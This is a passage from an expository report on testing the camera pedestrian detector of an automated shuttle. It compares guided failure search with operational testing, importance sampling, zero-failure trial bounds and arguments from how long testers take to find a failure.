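The horizon has the highest total in the range, so the program runs that scene. The detector takes 0.35 seconds, one frame too long, so the program has found a failing input on its fourth run. It adds the result to the data and refits the model. The predicted delay at 2.5 degrees rises from 0.20 to 0.28 seconds, so the next run will again be close to the horizon.

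The length scale is an assumption, and it can hide narrow bands of failure. If the detector also failed in a band one degree wide around 27 degrees, perhaps because of a reflection off one window, the runs at 20 and 35 degrees would not reveal it.

### How well guided search works

Bernhard encountered a narrow band of this kind when he tested YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, as the only sensor of a simulated car that braked when the detector correctly reported a pedestrian. He gave each of six methods 1,000 runs in each of eight situations. The first method chose runs at random. The second, pairwise testing, fixes its runs in advance so that every pair of settings, such as thick fog with a crouching pedestrian, occurs at least once. The third was evolutionary search. The other three fitted a model to earlier runs, as in the shuttle example, using linear regression, a neural network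 or a Gaussian process.

| Method | Failures in all eight situations (8,000 runs) | Failures in one left-turn situation (1,000 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 13 | 0 |
| Pairwise testing | 9 | 2 |
| Evolutionary search | 298 | 91 |
| Linear regression | 193 | 38 |
| Neural network | 339 | 38 |
| Gaussian process | 234 | 38 |

Every method that used feedback found far more failures than the two that did not, but such totals can count the same weakness many times. In the left-turn scenario, 80 of the 91 failures that evolutionary search found came from one weakness, which involved a slow pedestrian and the sun at exactly 0.47 degrees above the horizon. When the sun was below the horizon, the simulator switched on lights that made the pedestrian visible, and from about one degree upwards there was enough daylight. Between those two heights, the detector missed her in a dark corner of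 the image. After evolutionary search first found this gap, it kept the sun at the same height and changed details that made no difference, such as the pedestrian's clothes.

The Gaussian process found that weakness only once, because its smooth curve averaged out the gap. Most of its 38 failures involved thick fog. A developer who ran only one of these methods would have formed a different idea of what was wrong with the detector.

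The number of failures also depends on how runs are scored. Bernhard divided the shortest time to collision during a run by one plus the number of false detections, and counted the run as a failure if the result was 0.1 seconds or less. A car that never came closer than 0.8 seconds to a collision, but reported seven pedestrians who weren't there, would therefore count as having failed. Because he trained and tested the detector entirely on simulated images, the failures can guide tests on a real camera but don't show that a real camera has the same weakness.

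Feedback can also make a search worse. In the situation with a pedestrian walking towards the car, evolutionary search needed more than three times as many runs as random choice to find its second failure. In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) show more clearly how this happens. They tested a motion planner without a camera, varying the car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. A full grid of 1,331 runs had revealed two kinds of failure, in which either the car left the road or the planner could find no solution. They then checked how quickly Bayesian optimisation would find both.

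Whether the search found both kinds of failure depended on the rule for choosing the next run. Thompson sampling, which draws one random curve that fits the data so far and tests its worst point, found both kinds in all 20 attempts, in fewer than 100 runs on average. A greedier rule picks the scene most likely to give a worse result than any so far. When the score was based on how far the car drifted sideways, this rule missed one kind of failure in five of ten attempts because it stayed close to the first failure it found.

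Awasthi and colleagues describe their method as orders of magnitude more efficient than the grid, but that comparison makes the method look better than it is. The grid contained 52 failures of one kind and 56 of the other, so picking grid points at random would take only about 37 runs on average to find both. With six parameters, one of their searches took 472 runs to find a kind of failure that made up 3.6 per cent of the grid, where random picking would need about 28. Guided search is worthwhile when failures are rare, as they were for Bernhard, whose random runs failed about once in 600. The team also stopped each search once it had found both kinds of failure, and it knew there were two because it had already run the grid. Testers of the shuttle won't know in advance how many kinds to look for.

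Programs can vary the traffic as well as the weather. *Acceleration method for generating perception failure scenarios based on editing Markov process* (2024) describes a search that adjusts how likely surrounding vehicles are to make each manoeuvre, so that perception failures become more frequent.

### Predictors trained on earlier failures

When failures are very rare, a program may run for days without finding one to learn from. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, avoided this problem by learning from the failures of weaker versions of the same system. One of their tasks was to keep a simulated humanoid standing. After 300,000 training attempts, a typical controller fell only about once in 110,000 attempts, but it had fallen much more often early in training.

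For each training attempt, the team had recorded the starting position, the stage of training and whether the attempt failed. They used these records to train a second network to predict the probability of failure for any starting position. The program then searched for a failure in the finished controller by drawing a random batch of starting positions and running the controller from the one with the highest predicted risk. It repeated this with a fresh batch until the controller failed.

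For the humanoid, the median search took 33 attempts, against 110,000 with random testing. Across the five controllers tested, the median saving was a factor of 3,100. The other task was driving round a simulated track without hitting a wall. There the median search took 5 attempts against 1,000, and the median saving was a factor of 198. These factors count attempts only. With the time needed to train the predictor included, the search was 61 times faster for the humanoid and 27 times faster for driving. The driving test varied only the shape of the track, so it provides no evidence about fog or pedestrians. (The paper also uses the predictor to estimate failure rates, through a correction called importance sampling.)

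For the shuttle, the developer could train such a predictor on the thousands of simulated misses by the spring version of the detector, then use it to rank scenes for testing the autumn version. This works if the autumn version fails in the same kinds of scene, only less often. If retraining has fixed the low-sun problem but the detector now misses people in reflective jackets at night, the predictor will keep directing testers to low-sun scenes. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They also tried repeating the starting positions that had caused failures during training. One humanoid controller passed all of them but could still fall from others.

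### Generated images and written scenes

Image generators let testers go beyond the streets and people available in a simulator. The tester supplies a text description, a starting image or both, and a search program can steer the generator towards images that the detector gets wrong. Somebody still has to confirm the label of each image, as the mislabelled house numbers in Riccio and Tonella's study showed.

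*AUTHENTICATION* (2025) describes a search of this kind with Stable Diffusion XL, a public image generator. The generator produced pictures of cars on roads in various conditions, and in 6.58 per cent of them the detector missed the car, misclassified it or reported objects that weren't there. The paper measures how similar 76 generated images are to the original and finds no significant difference between those that caused errors and those that did not. It takes this as a sign that the failing images are not especially unrealistic. But if the percentage refers to those 76 images, only five caused errors, and the comparison could hardly have detected a difference. Some of the pictures also contained uneven road markings or stray text.

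A generator can produce traffic situations instead of pictures. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained one to take any initial arrangement of traffic at a four-way intersection and generate ways the automated vehicle could fail from there. It needed no outside data or knowledge of how the vehicle's software works. It produced a wide variety of failures, whereas a single optimiser tends to keep finding the same one, as Bernhard's did at sunset. These failures concern how vehicles move, so someone would still have to render the scenes as images for a camera test.

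Language models can take over part of the expert's job, thinking up situations to test. An engineer might give one the shuttle's ODD, its list of known failures and the simulator's file format, and ask for 20 new scenes. One of them might be the man carrying a tall mirror. The simulator runs the scenes that load, and the engineer includes the results in the next request. This could extend a search beyond a fixed list of parameters, which neither Bayesian optimisation nor an evolutionary search can do. To check whether it does, the developer should compare the model's 20 scenes with 20 from an experienced tester and 20 drawn at random.

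*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, lists several ways generated tests go wrong. Image models don't always follow a text description when exact details of an object matter. A request for a child half hidden by a bin may produce a child standing beside one, which is a much easier test. Scenes can also change abruptly from one frame to the next. This is a serious problem for a requirement measured in tenths of a second, because a pedestrian whose coat changes colour between frames may confuse a tracker in a way no real pedestrian would. In some generated scenes, the road user meant to endanger the automated vehicle collided with another road user first.

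### Objects placed in the scene

Testers can also change something physical in front of the camera. They can hide part of a sign with a branch or poster, add graffiti, or use a pattern designed to mislead a network, such as the rucksack sticker. Depending on the object, the detector may miss a person or sign, misclassify it, or detect it too late. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite earlier work that used misleading billboards and altered road surfaces against systems that steer directly from the image. The tester controls the object and its position, and watches how the detector's confidence changes as the vehicle approaches.

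Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested stop-sign detection in a simulator and compared the results with recordings from a test vehicle. They ran five detectors on each approach to the sign and averaged their confidence scores. The detectors had to identify the sign confidently before the car came within its stopping distance, which at 30 mph with a one-second reaction time is 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet. Fog and low sun reduced performance the most. The detectors were less consistent when the sign was partly hidden, and performance fell further when the weather was also bad. However, the average confidence can be high even when one detector misses the sign completely, and a vehicle may use only that detector. All five were also trained on general photographs, so the results may not hold for a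 detector trained for driving.

The shuttle routinely passes partly hidden signs because branches grow over them every summer. The developer can count the affected signs on the loop.

### What each kind of search finds and records

| Kind of search | Finds well | Tends to miss | Record of how testers or programs chose the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-designed scenes | Failures with a cause that someone can reason about | Anything nobody thinks of; rare combinations | Only if testers write down passes and reasons as well as failures |
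| Review of recorded drives | Real failures in ordinary traffic | People the detector never reported; events that did not occur while recording | Yes, if the developer keeps the filter settings and the unflagged video |
| Fixed image changes | Sensitivity to blur, noise and similar damage; differences between versions | Local effects such as glare; new situations | Complete, and anyone can repeat it |
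| Evolutionary search | Many variants of a narrow weakness | Other weaknesses, once it has found one | Complete, if the log includes every run, the settings and the random seed |
| Bayesian optimisation and similar models | Weaknesses that build up gradually across a range | Narrow gaps; parameters outside the chosen ranges | Complete on the same terms, with the model and selection rule |
| Learned failure predictors | Rare failures that resemble those of earlier versions | Weaknesses that are new in the latest version | Partial: a ranking exists, but the reasons for it are hard to read |
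| Generated images and written scenes | Situations outside the simulator's stock | Exact details that the tester asked for; consistent video | Only if testers keep the requests, the model version and the rejected outputs |
| Objects placed in the scene | Effects of hidden, damaged or deliberately misleading objects | Failures that need no special object | Yes for the object and its position; often not for the designs that had no effect |

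## Finding failures compared with measuring how often they occur

Even a complete log of a search, with every scene, setting and result, doesn't show how often the shuttle's detector will fail on the loop, because the search was designed to find failures. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) separates two goals that software testers often pursue together. Debug testing looks for failures so that developers can fix them. It includes adversarial testing and tests designed to exercise every part of a program. Operational testing draws inputs from the operational profile and records any failures that occur.

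Both kinds of testing can improve a system, because developers fix the failures that either kind finds. Most testers believed that looking for failures was the better way to make a program reliable. Frankl and colleagues examined this belief mathematically by comparing how likely a program is to fail in use after each kind of testing and the repairs that follow.

### Which kind of testing leaves the better system

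They avoid counting "faults", because different changes to a program can cure the same failures, and two teams could therefore count different numbers of faults in it. Instead they use the failure region, a set of failing inputs that one fix removes. The shuttle's low-sun misses form a failure region if one round of retraining cures them all. A region has a failure rate *q*, the chance that an input in real use falls inside it, and a detection rate *d*, the chance that a single debug test does. If the program has one failure region and the testers run *T* tests, its expected failure probability after repair is

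after debug testing: *q*(1 − *d*)^*T*

after operational testing: *q*(1 − *q*)^*T*

The term (1 − *d*)^*T* is the chance that all *T* tests miss the region, in which case the failure probability stays at *q*. If any test hits the region, the fix reduces the failure probability to zero. Debug testing is therefore better whenever *d* is larger than *q*. If each debug test costs ten times as much, *d* has to be about ten times *q*.

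Suppose the shuttle's testers sort pedestrian encounters into 20 kinds and run 50 tests of each, while an operational tester samples 1,000 encounters in proportion to how often each kind really occurs. The table compares two possible weaknesses, using invented figures.

| | Weakness in low sun | Weakness in ordinary daylight |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real encounters that are of this kind | 1% | 60% |
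| Failures within this kind | 10% | 1% |
| Failure probability before testing | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Chance that debug testing misses the weakness | 0.5% | 61% |
| Chance that operational testing misses it | 37% | 0.2% |
| Expected failure probability after debug testing | 0.000005 | 0.0036 |
| Expected failure probability after operational testing | 0.0004 | 0.000015 |

Debug testing does better with the low sun because a twentieth of its tests cover a kind of scene that makes up only a hundredth of real encounters. The scenes with the daylight weakness make up more than half of real encounters but also get only a twentieth of the tests, and debug testing usually misses the problem. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) applied the same model to automated vehicles and also found that neither testing chosen scenarios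 nor accumulating miles is always better.

When a program has several failure regions, a testing method can find more failures and still be less likely to reduce the failure rate to a target. Frankl and colleagues describe a program with one large region, whose failure rate is 0.01, and five small ones of 0.001 each. The testers have six tests and want to reduce the total from 0.015 to 0.01 or less, so they must remove either the large region or all five small ones. Debug testers run one test on each region, with a 50 per cent chance of hitting each small one and a 1 per cent chance of hitting the large one. They have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 9 per cent for operational testing. But their chance of reaching the target is only 4.1 per cent, compared with 5.8 per cent for operational testing, because each of the six operational tests could hit the large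 region.

In the extreme case, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare", testers keep finding failures but the program hardly becomes more reliable. Real software can contain many faults whose removal would make little difference. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of normal operation.

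These comparisons use averages, but a developer ships one particular system. Pizza and Strigini (1998), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Testing Methods in Improving Programs*, therefore looked at the spread of results across programs. One testing method can give better average reliability than another and still leave more programs unacceptably unreliable. They found stronger arguments for operational testing than earlier studies had. Their models, like that of Frankl and colleagues, assume that every fix removes its failure region and creates no new failures. This assumption is doubtful for a neural network because retraining can change its output on any image.

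When failures are very rare, operational testing will almost never find one, so debug testing offers the only hope of further improvement. Frankl and colleagues stress that debug testing still can't show how reliable the resulting system is, so reliability has to be measured separately.

### How many failure-free trials a claim needs

Suppose the developer wants to show that the detector fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters with a pedestrian in the shuttle's path. A tester draws *n* encounters at random from the operational profile, and the detector passes them all. If its true failure probability were *p*, the chance of that happening would be

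(1 − *p*)^*n*

The developer wants this chance to be no more than a small number *α* if the detector only just misses the target. So

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ *α*

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(*α*)

*n* ≥ ln(*α*) / ln(1 − *p*)

The inequality turns round in the last line because ln(1 − *p*) is negative. For small *p* it is almost exactly −*p*, which gives

*n* ≥ −ln(*α*) / *p*

For 95 per cent confidence, *α* is 0.05 and −ln(*α*) is about 3.0. With *p* = 0.0001, the developer needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. The confidence level means that a detector that fails once in 10,000 encounters, or more often, has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that a detector that has passed is 95 per cent likely to be good enough.

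The system does not pass if it fails even once. The developer could have decided at the start to allow one failure, but the test would then have needed about 47,000 encounters. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that a developer who planned for no failures can't continue the test after the first one, because that gives a bad system another chance to pass by luck.

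The trials also have to be independent. The shuttle's camera records 20 frames a second, so if one man stood in front of the parked shuttle for 25 minutes and the detector reported him in every frame, the developer would have 30,000 passes but hardly more information than the first one gave. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives the same bound for camera perception and counts one frame for every 1 to 10 metres driven. It then estimates how many labelled frames would be needed to show that automated cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers in Germany, where there was one road death per 250 million kilometres in 2019. The lowest estimate is 1.5 trillion frames, which would cost about €1.16 trillion to label, a third of the country's GDP that year. Several of the inputs are guesses, including how much safer than human drivers the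 cars should be, but no plausible guess makes the task affordable.

### The same bound in kilometres

ISO 21448 contains an example that expresses the requirement as a distance. It assumes that hazardous events follow a Poisson process, which means that they occur independently and at a constant average rate per kilometre. If the rate is *A*, the chance of driving a distance *τ* without an event is e^(−*Aτ*). Setting this equal to *α* gives

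*τ* = −ln(*α*) / *A*

where *A* is now the highest acceptable rate. (The standard uses *α* for the confidence level itself, so Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, give the formula with 1 − *α* in place of *α*.)

If the acceptable rate is one hazardous event per 10 million kilometres, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a vehicle meets it requires about 30 million kilometres of driving without such an event. A single shuttle driving 200 kilometres a day would need 411 years. The weaker claim considered earlier, fewer than one missed or late detection per 100,000 kilometres, requires 300,000 kilometres without one. One shuttle would cover that distance in about four years, and a fleet of 20 would cover it in 75 days.

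Betschinske and colleagues note that the standard doesn't prescribe a confidence level. The choice matters a lot because the multiplier −ln(*α*) is 1.0 at 63 per cent confidence, 3.0 at 95 per cent and 4.6 at 99 per cent. An assessor who reads only that a shuttle "completed its validation distance" can't tell which confidence level the developer used.

The test drives must also contain the same scenes as ordinary service, in the same proportions. If the developer cancels test drives whenever the sun is low, 300,000 kilometres without a miss is evidence only about driving at other times.

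### Where adversarial tests break the calculation

The derivation starts from (1 − *p*)^*n*, which assumes that each trial fails with probability *p*, the failure probability in real use. An adversarial test fails with probability *d*, which depends on what the tester chose to try. After *n* passes, the developer can at most conclude that *d* is small, and the calculation does not connect *d* to *p*. Even the conclusion about *d* requires tests drawn independently from one fixed distribution, but testers and search programs use each result to choose the next test.

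Passing 30,000 tests much harder than real traffic would prove at least as much as passing 30,000 ordinary encounters if the testers were at least as likely to hit every remaining weakness as real traffic is. Frankl and colleagues call this condition a very strong assumption when they compare the two kinds of testing. It fails for the man with the tall mirror. People may carry mirrors across the road every week if there is a glazier's shop on the loop, but if no tester thinks of mirrors, *d* is zero for that weakness, and the chance of passing every test is (1 − 0)^*n* = 1 however large *n* is.

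When adversarial tests do produce failures, the failure rate in the tests is usually higher than the rate in normal driving, as with the 40 failures in 100 chosen scenes. The developer can correct for this if it knows how much higher the test rate is.

### Weighting the hard cases

The simplest correction is to measure the failure probability separately for each kind of scene and combine the results according to how common each kind is. Zhao and colleagues write the overall probability as

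*p* = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + … + *pₙrₙ*

where *pᵢ* is the failure probability within kind *i* and *rᵢ* is that kind's share of real use. Testers can run as many low-sun scenes as they like, because the small share of low sun in real traffic scales the result back down.

Importance sampling applies the same idea to individual tests. Let *r*(*x*) be how often scene *x* occurs in real use and *s*(*x*) how often the test program draws it. Each failure then counts with the weight

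*w*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) / *s*(*x*)

and the estimate of *p* is the sum of the weights of all failures divided by the number of tests. A scene that the program draws 50 times too often counts for a fiftieth. On average the estimate equals the true failure probability, provided that the program has some chance of drawing every scene in which the detector could really fail.

Suppose 1 per cent of the shuttle's encounters occur in low sun, but the test program samples low-sun scenes half the time. A failure in low sun then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and a failure in any other scene has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. In 2,000 tests, the detector fails in 100 of the 1,000 low-sun scenes and in none of the others. The raw failure rate is 5 per cent, but the weighted estimate is 100 × 0.02/2,000 = 0.001, or one failure in 1,000 encounters.

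If all the detector's failures do occur in low sun, the developer needs about 1,900 tests drawn this way, rather than 100,000 drawn at real frequencies, to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the estimate. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar reduction for a traffic-sign classifier. Its method, which uses a neural network to find a good way of drawing the tests, needed 43 times fewer samples to reach a relative error of 10 per cent.

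In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used recorded driving to train simulated vehicles to confront the vehicle under test with dangerous manoeuvres. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site for automated vehicles, the team removed the long spans in which everyone behaves as expected and kept moments such as another driver running a red light. They then tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban tracks among simulated traffic. They report that this speeds up evaluation by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 without biasing the result. At that rate, a test that needed 30 million kilometres would need between 300 and 30,000. But the surrounding cars existed only in software, so the experiment doesn't show what a camera would have missed. The result is also unbiased only relative to the team's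 model of how people drive.

### Failures that the weighting misses

In the shuttle's 2,000 tests, the 1,000 scenes without low sun produced no failures. By the zero-failure bound, the detector could still fail in up to 0.3 per cent of such scenes, three times the overall estimate. The problem gets worse as the test program becomes more focused. Suppose the program is adjusted after early failures to draw low sun 99 per cent of the time, and the detector always misses people in reflective jackets at night, who make up 1 in 500 encounters. The true failure probability is then about 0.003, of which low sun contributes only 0.001.

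Only about 20 of the 2,000 tests now fall outside low sun, and there is a 96 per cent chance that none of them contains a reflective jacket. In that case the developer reports a failure probability of about 0.001, with an apparent error of 7 per cent, although the true probability is three times as high. In the other 4 per cent of campaigns, a single jacket carries a weight of 99 and raises the estimate to about 0.05. The method is unbiased because its estimates average to the true value over many campaigns, but a developer runs only one campaign and will almost certainly underestimate the failure probability.

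Arief and colleagues warn that rarity can cause "dangerous underestimation" of the true failure rate, and that this is extremely hard to detect. The shuttle's data would not look odd, because the low-sun failures agree closely with one another. An earlier paper, *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), showed that two established methods for estimating how often rare events occur can also underestimate without detection. It offers a method whose guarantee depends on an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity. Roughly, if a scene causes a failure, making it more severe in any respect must also cause one. Camera perception doesn't always meet this assumption. Bernhard's detector missed a pedestrian when the sun was just above the horizon but not when it was below.

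A simple precaution is to draw half the tests at their real frequencies and use the search to select the other half. No failure can then have a weight above 2. With 1,000 ordinary encounters among the 2,000 tests, the chance of including at least one reflective jacket rises from 4 to 86 per cent. The drawback is that the developer saves fewer tests by using the search. The tests would still almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in a million encounters, unless the search happened to find it.

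### How often scenes occur

Every weight contains *r*(*x*), so any error in the estimated real-world frequencies carries over to the result. If low sun makes up 3 per cent of the shuttle's encounters and the developer assumes 1 per cent, the estimate from the 2,000 tests is a third of what it should be. The ODD specifies which scenes the shuttle may meet, but not how often. Zhao and colleagues point out that it becomes an operational profile only when somebody assigns a frequency to each scene.

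Researchers can measure how often vehicle movements occur by observing traffic. According to CCAT's *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), the data behind Mcity's simulations come from intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit, where sensors classify each road user and record its speed and direction. A few such measurements describe a car cutting in, and after recording enough traffic, an analyst can count how often cut-ins happen at a given speed and distance.

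Almost no camera frame occurs twice, so nobody can count how often a particular one appears. The developer has to describe images by a short list of conditions, such as the height of the sun and the colour of a coat, and count how often each condition occurs. Combinations of conditions need their own counts. If low sun occurs in 1 per cent of encounters and dark coats in 30 per cent, multiplying the two gives 0.3 per cent. But low sun and dark coats are both more common in winter, so the true figure might be 0.5 per cent.

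Anything missing from the list must still appear in the tests in its natural proportions. If every test of low sun uses the same person walking quickly across a clean, dry street, the failure rate applies only to that person and those conditions. A traffic sensor on a pole can't measure how often the shuttle's windscreen is smeared or a shop window causes a reflection, although both change the image. For scenes that an expert invents, even *s*(*x*) is unknown, because nobody knows how likely the expert was to think of them. It is also unknown for most image generators, where a short text request can produce many different pictures. The developer can use failures found with these scenes or images to make repairs, but can't weight them to estimate how often failures occur.

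Real frequencies also change. Zhao and colleagues mention new roads and roadworks, and Putze and colleagues note that a vehicle's choice of route affects what it meets. If the developer suspends service on the west-facing street before sunset, low sun becomes rarer on the loop and the developer has to recalculate all the weights.

### Attempts to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the distance that field tests require. They found that every approach had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. Some can still greatly reduce the distance required in the right circumstances.

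One of the better-developed ideas is to split the hazardous event into parts and measure each separately. If the shuttle meets a pedestrian in its path every 10 kilometres, a limit of one miss per 100,000 kilometres amounts to one miss per 10,000 encounters. The 300,000 kilometres of driving then become 30,000 encounters, some of which might come from recordings by other vehicles with the same camera, if the developer can show that the scenes are equivalent. The developer can also measure separately how often a miss leads to injury. If only one miss in 20 would injure anyone, the limit on misses can be 20 times the limit on injuries, and the required driving distance shrinks by the same factor. Putze and colleagues criticise the standard's version of this calculation for not adding up the different hazardous behaviours that lead to the same harm, and for treating the fractions as independent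 of the system. The fraction of misses that injure someone would be higher for a faster shuttle, for example.

Redundancy could reduce the testing needed even further if the detectors failed independently. If the shuttle had two such detectors and missed a pedestrian only when both failed, each could fail once in 100 encounters and the pair would still fail only once in 10,000. About 370 failure-free trials of each would then be enough. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks on simple image-recognition tasks, however, and found that the errors of even the most different networks had a correlation of about 0.6. With that correlation, two detectors that each fail once in 100 encounters would both fail about once in 165, roughly 60 times as often as independent detectors would.

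Developers can also learn from near misses. Extreme value analysis fits a curve to the worst values seen so far and extends it to values that haven't occurred yet. Developers could record the shuttle's detection delay at every encounter and use delays of 0.20 and 0.25 seconds to estimate how often a delay will exceed 0.3 seconds. Betschinske and colleagues describe this method as very promising because studies that applied it to collision risk needed much less driving than the zero-failure method, but the results depended heavily on the choice of measure. The method also assumes that long delays have the same causes as moderate ones. This may not hold for a person with a mirror, whom the shuttle may fail to detect before hitting them, without ever having recorded a moderate delay.

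The proposal closest to adversarial testing is to send test vehicles along especially difficult routes and correct the result by importance sampling. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that had done this on real roads. They regard the method as hypothetical because so many features of a route affect the system, and nobody has a good model of how often those features occur.

Simulation could supply far more trials than road testing, but they would help estimate the real failure rate only if the simulator's failure rate were close to it. Zhao and colleagues propose a test for this called Risk Estimation Fidelity, which a simulator passes if its estimate is close enough to the real one at a chosen level of confidence. In their hypothetical example, 500 road runs produce 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4 per cent, and an improved simulator comes within the permitted two percentage points.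 They then run 50,000 simulated scenes and widen the resulting interval by two points on each side, which puts the real rate between 0.7 and 5.0 per cent with 90 per cent confidence. The 500 road runs alone give a narrower interval of 2.1 to 4.7 per cent at the same confidence, so the simulation did not make the estimate more precise. Zhao and colleagues present the example as a demonstration and say that a stricter tolerance would narrow the interval. Showing that a simulator meets a stricter tolerance would take more runs, both on the road and in the simulator.

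## What the time taken to find a failure shows

A developer who can't calculate a failure rate from adversarial tests may still argue from how hard the detector was to break. Suppose the shuttle's testers spend 200 hours on the autumn version and find no failing input. The developer might reason as follows:

1. Skilled testers tried hard to make the detector fail.
2. They needed a long time to find a failure, or found none.
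3. Such testers would have found a serious weakness sooner.
4. So the detector probably has no serious weakness.

People reason the same way when they see no keys in a tidy drawer and conclude that the keys are elsewhere. That works because they would have seen the keys if they were there. A log of the shuttle tests can support the claims about effort and time, but a log of a search that found nothing doesn't show that the testers would have found a serious weakness if the detector had one.

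### Whether the testers tried hard

Recorded hours can overstate the effort spent finding a failure. *COM2SENSE* (2021) used the hiring platform's working times for crowd workers who wrote sentences meant to fool a language model. Those times are probably too long because they include periods when workers were inactive. The shuttle testers' paid hours also include time spent waiting for sunset.

The tools also affect how long a search takes. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared search programs on the same two driving systems. The paper's own program predicts whether a fast, crude simulator and a slow, detailed one would give the same result for a scene, and uses the slow one only when it predicts different results. It found each failure up to three times faster than a search that ran every scene in the slow simulator. A developer who changed search programs between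 the spring and autumn versions could therefore see the time per failure triple or fall to a third with no change in the detector.

Good record-keeping addresses much of this objection. The developer can log active hours and the number of runs, and describe the testers' tools, their access to the system and how they were paid. An assessor can then judge whether the effort was serious. When comparing two versions, the developer can also keep all of these conditions the same.

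### How to count the hours

The zero-failure bound works for hours as well as kilometres if testers find failures at a constant average rate. After 200 hours without a failure, the developer can state with 95 per cent confidence that this discovery rate is below 3.0/200, or 0.015 per hour. That still allows one failure every 67 hours, or three in the next 200. The discovery rate depends on the testers and their methods as much as on the detector, so it isn't a failure rate for the loop.

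An estimate of the average time to find a failure should include the hours spent on searches that found none. Suppose five testers each have up to 40 hours. Three find a failure, after 5, 12 and 30 hours, and two run out of time. The three successful searches average 15.7 hours, which ignores the 80 hours the other two testers spent. Statisticians call those two searches censored, because we know only that finding a failure would have taken more than 40 hours. If the discovery rate is constant, the right estimate is the total hours divided by the number of failures: (5 + 12 + 30 + 40 + 40) / 3, or about 42 hours. The median can be estimated without assuming a constant rate. It is 30 hours, because that is when the third of the five testers found a failure.

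The choice of average also matters when a developer reports search times, because a few long searches raise the mean more than the median. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (Sheng, Singh and colleagues, 2021), people asked a model questions about photographs until it gave a wrong answer. The mean time to find a wrong answer was 226 seconds, and the median was 167.

The discovery rate is seldom constant, partly because people learn. *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022) describes sessions in which the researchers themselves wrote questions to fool a model that answers questions about a text. In sessions with a single writer, the share of questions that fooled it rose from 0 to 44, 50 and then 61 per cent. Sessions with two writers, who were not always the same people, showed no clear trend. If the shuttle's testers test the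 spring version before the autumn version, what they learn will make the autumn version look easier to break than it is.

Tiredness has the opposite effect. Suppose a tester works at half her usual discovery rate after the first four hours of a day. The 200 hours she logs in 25 eight-hour days then count as only 150 fresh hours, and the bound rises from 0.015 to 0.02 per fresh hour. Programs can get stuck. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), searches that used one simulator stopped improving, and running them longer would probably have gained nothing. Searches that combined simulators kept improving slowly. Running a stuck program for another week adds hours to the log but little chance of finding a failure.

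Failure-free runs can also contain near misses. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) searched failure-free simulations for moments when the vehicle had come close to failing. It found many, and small changes to the scene turned many of them into failures. A developer who reports 200 hours without a failing input should therefore report the near misses too.

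The developer can remedy most of these problems by including the unfinished searches, keeping shifts short, and having each tester alternate between versions so that learning and tiredness affect both. None of these steps supports the claim that the testers would have found a serious weakness.

### A planner that 150 attempts did not defeat

In *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence*, Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues (2022) at MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, studied protections for planners that rely on camera-based detectors. They explicitly related the assurance a protection provides to the difficulty of finding a counterexample, which is a disturbance that makes the protected vehicle behave unsafely.

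In the example, an attacker put a printed pattern on a stop sign so that a detector would misclassify it. The attacker could vary the pattern's strength, the sign's height and the three angles of its orientation. The protection compared the outputs of two object detectors with the vehicle's GPS position and a map of stop signs. If the combination looked suspicious, it alerted the driver and switched off automated driving. A fully successful attack had to hide the sign without triggering a timely alert.

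The team started the search with 100 simulated drives, then ran 150 steps of Bayesian optimisation, the kind of search that found the shuttle's low-sun failure on its fourth run. Their search found no disturbance that made the vehicle behave unsafely. Each simulation took about an hour, and the whole effort more than ten days.

They then checked the simulator against a real vehicle in a car park, using three printed signs that had received a low, an average and a high score in simulation. The real scores differed from the simulated ones but ranked the signs in the same order. This is modest support for the simulator, since three signs would fall into a given order by chance one time in six. All three checks took place around midday under a partly cloudy sky.

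The number of attempts in a search is more informative than the time it took, which depends mainly on the speed of the simulator. At one second per call, 1,000 calls take 17 minutes, while at one hour per call they take six weeks. MITRE's search took ten days but made only 150 attempts, which is not many. The automated search in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning* (2022) needed hundreds to thousands of calls to an image generator and a classifier for each failure it found. The two tasks are too different for one to set a standard for the other, but a search as short as MITRE's would often have found no failure in the image classifier either.

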